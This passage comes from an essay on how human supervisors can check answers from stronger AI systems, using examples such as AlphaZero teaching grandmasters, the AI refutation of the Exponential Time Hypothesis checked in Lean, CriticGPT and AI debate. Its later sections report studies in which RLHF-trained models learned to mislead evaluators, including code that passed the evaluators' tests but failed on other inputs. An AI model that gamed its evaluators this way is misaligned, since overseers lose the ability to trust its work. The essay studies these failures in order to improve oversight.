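| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

With so few players, luck is hard to rule out. If each player were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve about 6% of the time. Similarly, if ten concepts changed and each were equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would go up about 5% of the time.

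Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small for their own counts. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. The smallest standard error such numbers can have is about 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still encouraging but much weaker evidence.

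The study also had no control group of grandmasters. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that players this strong already look for such moves routinely. A better test would show some players AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then give everyone the same final puzzles. The neural network student had a comparison of this kind, so the evidence that it learned something specific is stronger than the evidence that the grandmasters did. Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept, which seems right.

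In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that one grandmaster called an AlphaZero move "practically definitely a wrong move". Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. In those cases the right answer was within the player's hypothesis space, so the failure was closer to a labelling error than to an omission. Rejecting the move might also have been sensible in a real game, because a plan that works only with a long series of precise moves may suit AlphaZero better than a person with limited time.

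If the gains are real, a student can use examples to widen its supervisor's hypothesis space, even when nobody can put the new idea into words. This would help wherever supervisors have to judge a more capable system. But the study rewarded agreement with AlphaZero, which was reasonable only because AlphaZero's results had already shown it played better than people. If the student were wrong, the same lessons would teach its supervisors to make the same mistakes.

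### Tasks without a winner

Games are an unusually favourable case. AlphaGo's developers knew the rules exactly, so they could simulate millions of games, and every game ended in an indisputable win or loss. The lung clinic cannot simulate its patients, and its records do not show who was diagnosed correctly. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to test there than in science or medicine.

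Part of this objection has an answer. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to plan in Atari video games without being given the rules. Dean describes how the same general approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%, and the allocation of memory on computer chips by a similar amount. More specialized relatives of AlphaGo have found better methods for multiplying matrices and sorting data. So a system can find answers its developers had not thought of in problems other than games, and sometimes without knowing the rules in advance.

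All of these tasks still had a score that a computer could calculate. The best reply to the objection is therefore that a task needs an independent check, such as a rule for who wins. A patient's later health can also be a check, as in the knee study, though it takes time to observe and has many causes. Developers could not run 30 million trials on patients, but they could use a smaller number of outcomes to test the cases where a student and its supervisor disagree.

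The rules of Go make a win by half a point as good as a win by 20. Outside games, someone has to choose what to measure. If engineers reward a video compression program for small files at a given quality score, it may produce video that scores well but looks worse to viewers, and the engineers won't be able to tell from the score.

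## Answers that come with an argument

Unlike a game of Go, a mathematical problem has no final score, so an AI system that solves one has to supply a proof. People who could not have found the proof can still check it, or have a computer check it. In October 2026, AI systems refuted a hypothesis that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years, and a computer could verify the proofs step by step. Most arguments are harder to check. An AI system's review of code, for instance, is written in ordinary prose, which can sound convincing even when it is wrong.

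### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if it puts at least one of those switches in its named position. For example, a rule might require that switch 4 be on or switch 7 be off. The task is to decide whether any setting obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. Faster methods exist, and *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) gives the record in August 2026 as about 1.307^n steps, or roughly 4 × 10^11 for 100 switches.

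Researchers could keep lowering the 1.307, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that they could not bring it as close to 1 as they liked. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that, for some fixed number δ above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(δn) steps.

ETH became important because researchers can translate 3-SAT puzzles into many other problems, such as finding a round trip through every point of a network whose lines never cross. That translation turns a puzzle of size s into a network of size about s². An algorithm that handled networks of size N in 2^(N^0.4) steps would therefore solve the puzzle in about 2^(s^0.8) steps. ETH implies that this is impossible, so anyone who accepted ETH had to conclude that no such algorithm exists.

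Interia GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 published papers assumed ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers could be affected, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But Ryan Williams of MIT called himself "a prominent skeptic" of the hypothesis and said he felt vindicated, in an interview with the news agency AFP published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

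### Two algorithms found on the same day

On 16 October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes ETH, and the companies announced the results ten days later. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Both algorithms count all the settings that obey the rules, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

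Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain OpenAI's main method using an example with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both rules, and the method arrives at that number indirectly.

1. For each setting, score each rule 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, and multiply the two scores. Adding up the products over all eight settings gives 5.
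2. Now add a dial, T. Where the second rule mentions switch 2, substitute a blend of (1 − T) times switch 2 and T times switch 3. The total becomes 5 − 2T.
3. Turn the dial to 1. The second rule now mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate puzzles, one with three solutions and one with a single solution. Multiplying them gives 3.
4. Calculate the slope of the line at that point, which is −2, and follow the line back to T = 0. The answer is 5.

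Splitting a puzzle saves a great deal of work. Two separate groups of 50 switches take 2 × 2^50 attempts, compared with 2^100 for all 100 together. Large puzzles rarely split by themselves, but they nearly do at some positions of the dial. In a large puzzle the line becomes a curve, so the algorithm needs readings from several positions and several rates of change at each. Most of the difficulty is in limiting the work those readings take.

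According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm instead turns the puzzle into a network with a table of numbers at every node. It rewrites the count as a sum of easier counts, some added and some subtracted, then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network.

Both algorithms take at most about

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

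steps, where C is a constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any δ. It shrinks very slowly. With C equal to 1 and natural logarithms, it is about 0.36 when n is 10^100 and 0.07 when n is 10^10,000.

Neither algorithm is meant to be run. Dias and Lima calculate that if OpenAI's constant were 3, a puzzle would need more than about 10^126 switches before the general bound improved on trying every setting. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. For puzzles with as many rules as switches, Majdoddin lowered the size at which Anthropic's bound would beat the best existing methods from about 2^33,858 rules to 2^420, which is still about 10^126.

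### An answer that was always on the list

People have been able to say "ETH is false" since 1999 without any new concept, and Williams took the claim seriously. But nobody had conceived of a method that would prove it.

The denial of ETH is, however, like the catch-all hypothesis, because it is true if any sufficiently fast algorithm exists, including one that nobody has thought of. Decades of failed attempts to find such an algorithm were evidence for ETH only to the extent that people would probably have found one if it existed. Salmon's objection to the catch-all applies here too, since nobody knew how to estimate that probability, which in hindsight was low.

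The mistake also led researchers to reject correct answers they had already thought of on other problems. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Cao and Chen had conjectured that a fast algorithm for it exists, one whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed exponential in k. Others soon rejected the conjecture because of a proof that assumed ETH. After ETH was disproved, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proved that such an algorithm exists.

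*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the other results need only small repairs. The paper returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, so it rules out 2^(n^0.99) but allows the new algorithms. This weaker hypothesis still rules out the round-trip algorithm that takes 2^(N^0.4) steps.

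The Satisfiability Hypothesis is less precise than ETH. For certain problems, ETH had ruled out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps while allowing one that takes 2^(k log k), but the Satisfiability Hypothesis can't be used to distinguish the two. Given what happened in October, it seems prudent that Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses in case this one fails.

### What a proof checker settles

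Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a program can check. The author supplies definitions, a statement and a proof, and the program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader doesn't have to trust the author or understand the argument. OpenAI's system found its proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

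The program can't check whether the statement means what people think it means. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic warns in its documentation for another proof that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, which may not capture everything in the accompanying paper.

Suppose someone formalized the refutation of ETH as "There is a function that gives the right answer for every 3-SAT puzzle, and there is a step count below the bound." If nothing in the definitions connects the step count to the function, the statement is trivial, because the function can try every setting and the step count can be any small number. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long. To rule this out, a person has to read the definitions of "algorithm" and "step" and confirm that the count is the number of steps the algorithm takes. This takes care, because *Respect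 the P v NP Problem* describes computational complexity as "very messy to formulate technically".

Subtler gaps are possible. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes two versions of ETH. Refuting the original only requires showing that for every δ some algorithm takes 2^(δn) steps, even if each δ needs a different algorithm and nobody knows how to construct them. Refuting the other version requires a single algorithm that, for every δ, takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once the puzzles are large enough. The new algorithms refute this second version, and therefore the original too. But a formal proof that refuted only the original would look similar, and a careless reader could mistake it for the stronger result.

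The formal proof can also differ from the paper without being wrong. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than its paper does, but one still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

Even so, Lean greatly reduces what people have to check. For ten earlier OpenAI proofs, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. A supervisor who could not have written any of those pages may still be able to judge the statements.

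Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the written version almost impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, writes in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that Moshkovitz studied the proof for several weeks with colleagues and an AI model before being able to explain it to other specialists. Only some of the 372 results had Lean certificates. The release also included a partial result on the Hodge Conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and that result turned out to contain a sign error.

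People came to understand the refutation of ETH faster. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Those proofs weren't needed to establish that ETH is false, but unlike Lean's verdict, they help people see why the method works and where else it might apply. Impagliazzo told AFP that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thinking.

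### Code reviews written by a model

Few supervisors can ask for a formal proof. Someone reviewing a program usually has the code, a description of what it should do and limited time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a model could help. The models are old, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers knew where many of the bugs were.

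Researchers at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques. Other contractors compared critiques of the same code, and training rewarded the kinds of critique they preferred.

CriticGPT caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, while qualified people paid to review the code caught about 25%. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that people had rated flawless.

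The model also invented bugs, and did so more often than the human reviewers. The rate depended on how aggressively the researchers made it search. A more aggressive search found more real bugs but produced more false alarms. Contractors who worked with the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. Raters preferred these contractors' reviews to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

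The missed bugs suggest that people often fail to find faults that they would recognize if someone pointed them out. Similarly, engineers auditing coding benchmarks could recognize valid fixes that the tests had rejected. Reviewers can also settle many disputes about code by running it. If the critique is that a program crashes when a list is empty, the reviewer can run it with an empty list, but there is nothing to run if the critique is only that the design is "fragile".

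The 85% figure is limited evidence about unconceived alternatives because contractors had to think of each bug before inserting it. The test therefore measured how well the model found known kinds of mistake. The errors it found in "flawless" examples are better evidence that it could find things its supervisors had missed, though people still had to agree that they were errors.

### Judging an argument one could not have produced

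Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, depending on what the answer claims. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. Anyone with the data could confirm that figure by adding up the distances. Showing that no route was shorter took another 14 months and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, although the route itself did not change.

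Many off-list answers are of the harder kind. A new diagnosis may explain a patient's symptoms, but a supervisor also wants to know that no ordinary disease explains them equally well. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for different answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about a story that the debaters could read but they could not. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, so the judges had some evidence that did not depend on either debater's honesty. They also chose between two answers, one of which was always right, whereas a judge of off-list answers can't assume that any of them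 is right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, reports an experiment on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. Participants judged factual claims after talking either to two AI advisers on opposite sides or to a single adviser. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate overall, with a gain of about 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 for sceptics. Debate therefore helped less when the truth conflicted with what the judge already believed, as it often does when a supervisor meets an unfamiliar answer.

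A single persuasive system can lead people to wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while chatting with either a human or an AI model that argued for a particular answer. The AI model was more persuasive than the humans, who were paid to succeed. It raised people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

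Models can also learn to mislead without being instructed to, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). They trained models to earn approval from evaluators, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved more answers, but the models were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 points on programming tasks. Some of the programs became harder to read, and some passed the tests that evaluators wrote but failed on other inputs.

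A student trained on a supervisor's verdicts learns to satisfy whatever check the supervisor applies. If persuasive errors pass that check, training makes those errors more common.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false but every step looks plausible, an honest critic may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the error. Lean avoids this problem because it checks every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that one system break its claim into smaller ones while the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win without doing much more computation than its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. The result is a theorem about idealized debaters, not a test with people.

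### When most new answers are wrong

When right answers are rare, most of the answers a good reviewer accepts can still be wrong. Suppose a student gives 1,000 off-list answers, of which 20 are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then accepts 18 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the accepted answers are right.

The share of answers that are right before review matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If 100 of the 1,000 answers were right, the same reviewer would accept 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers would be right. In the original example, if the student learned to make its wrong answers more convincing, and the share of them that the reviewer accepted rose from 10% to 28%, only 18 of about 292 accepted answers, or 6%, would be right. Wen and colleagues measured this 18-point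 increase on programming tasks.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates examines the 116 accepted answers. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second accepts 90% of the 18 right answers and 10% of the 98 wrong ones, leaving 16.2 and 9.8 on average. About 62% of the answers that both accept are right. The odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 49, and each independent acceptance multiplies them by 90%/10%, or 9. With a third such reviewer, about 94% of the answers that all three accept would be right.

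The result of that calculation depends mostly on the reviewers making their errors independently. Suppose that 50 of the 980 wrong answers contain a mistake that both reviewers always miss. Each reviewer still accepts 98 wrong answers, so testing them separately would give the same 10% error rate. The table shows what happens when they work together.

| Additional reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
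|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Shares the 50-answer blind spot | 16.2 | 52.5 | 24% |
| Accepts every wrong answer the other accepted | 16.2 | 98 | 14% |

In the third row, the reviewers reject nearly all the wrong answers outside the blind spot but accept the 50 inside it. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot would lower the share slightly, to about 23%, because that reviewer would reject some right answers and none of the 50. In the last row, the extra review makes the result worse for the same reason.

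AI reviewers probably share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A supervisor who consults three leading models may therefore learn little more than from consulting one.

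Proof checkers can overlap in the same way. For the proof that NDTV describes, Anthropic's repository explains how to run a second, independently written checker called nanoda. If a bug in Lean's own program let a false step through, nanoda would probably catch it. But both programs check the same formal statement. Suppose proof checking accepts all 20 right answers and rejects all but 5 of the 980 wrong ones, and the formal statements of those 5 do not mean what people think they mean. Then 80% of the accepted answers are right, and adding more proof checkers would not raise that figure, though a person might raise it by reading the 25 accepted statements.

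Supervisors can check whether two reviewers make the same mistakes by planting answers they know to be wrong. If each reviewer accepts 10% of them and their mistakes are independent, both should accept about 10 out of 1,000. Reviewers with the blind spot in the example would both accept about 54. But like the bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted, planted errors are ones somebody has thought of, so the test will not reveal a blind spot that nobody has thought of. To find one, the supervisor needs other evidence, such as the results of running the program on new inputs or following the patient for a year.
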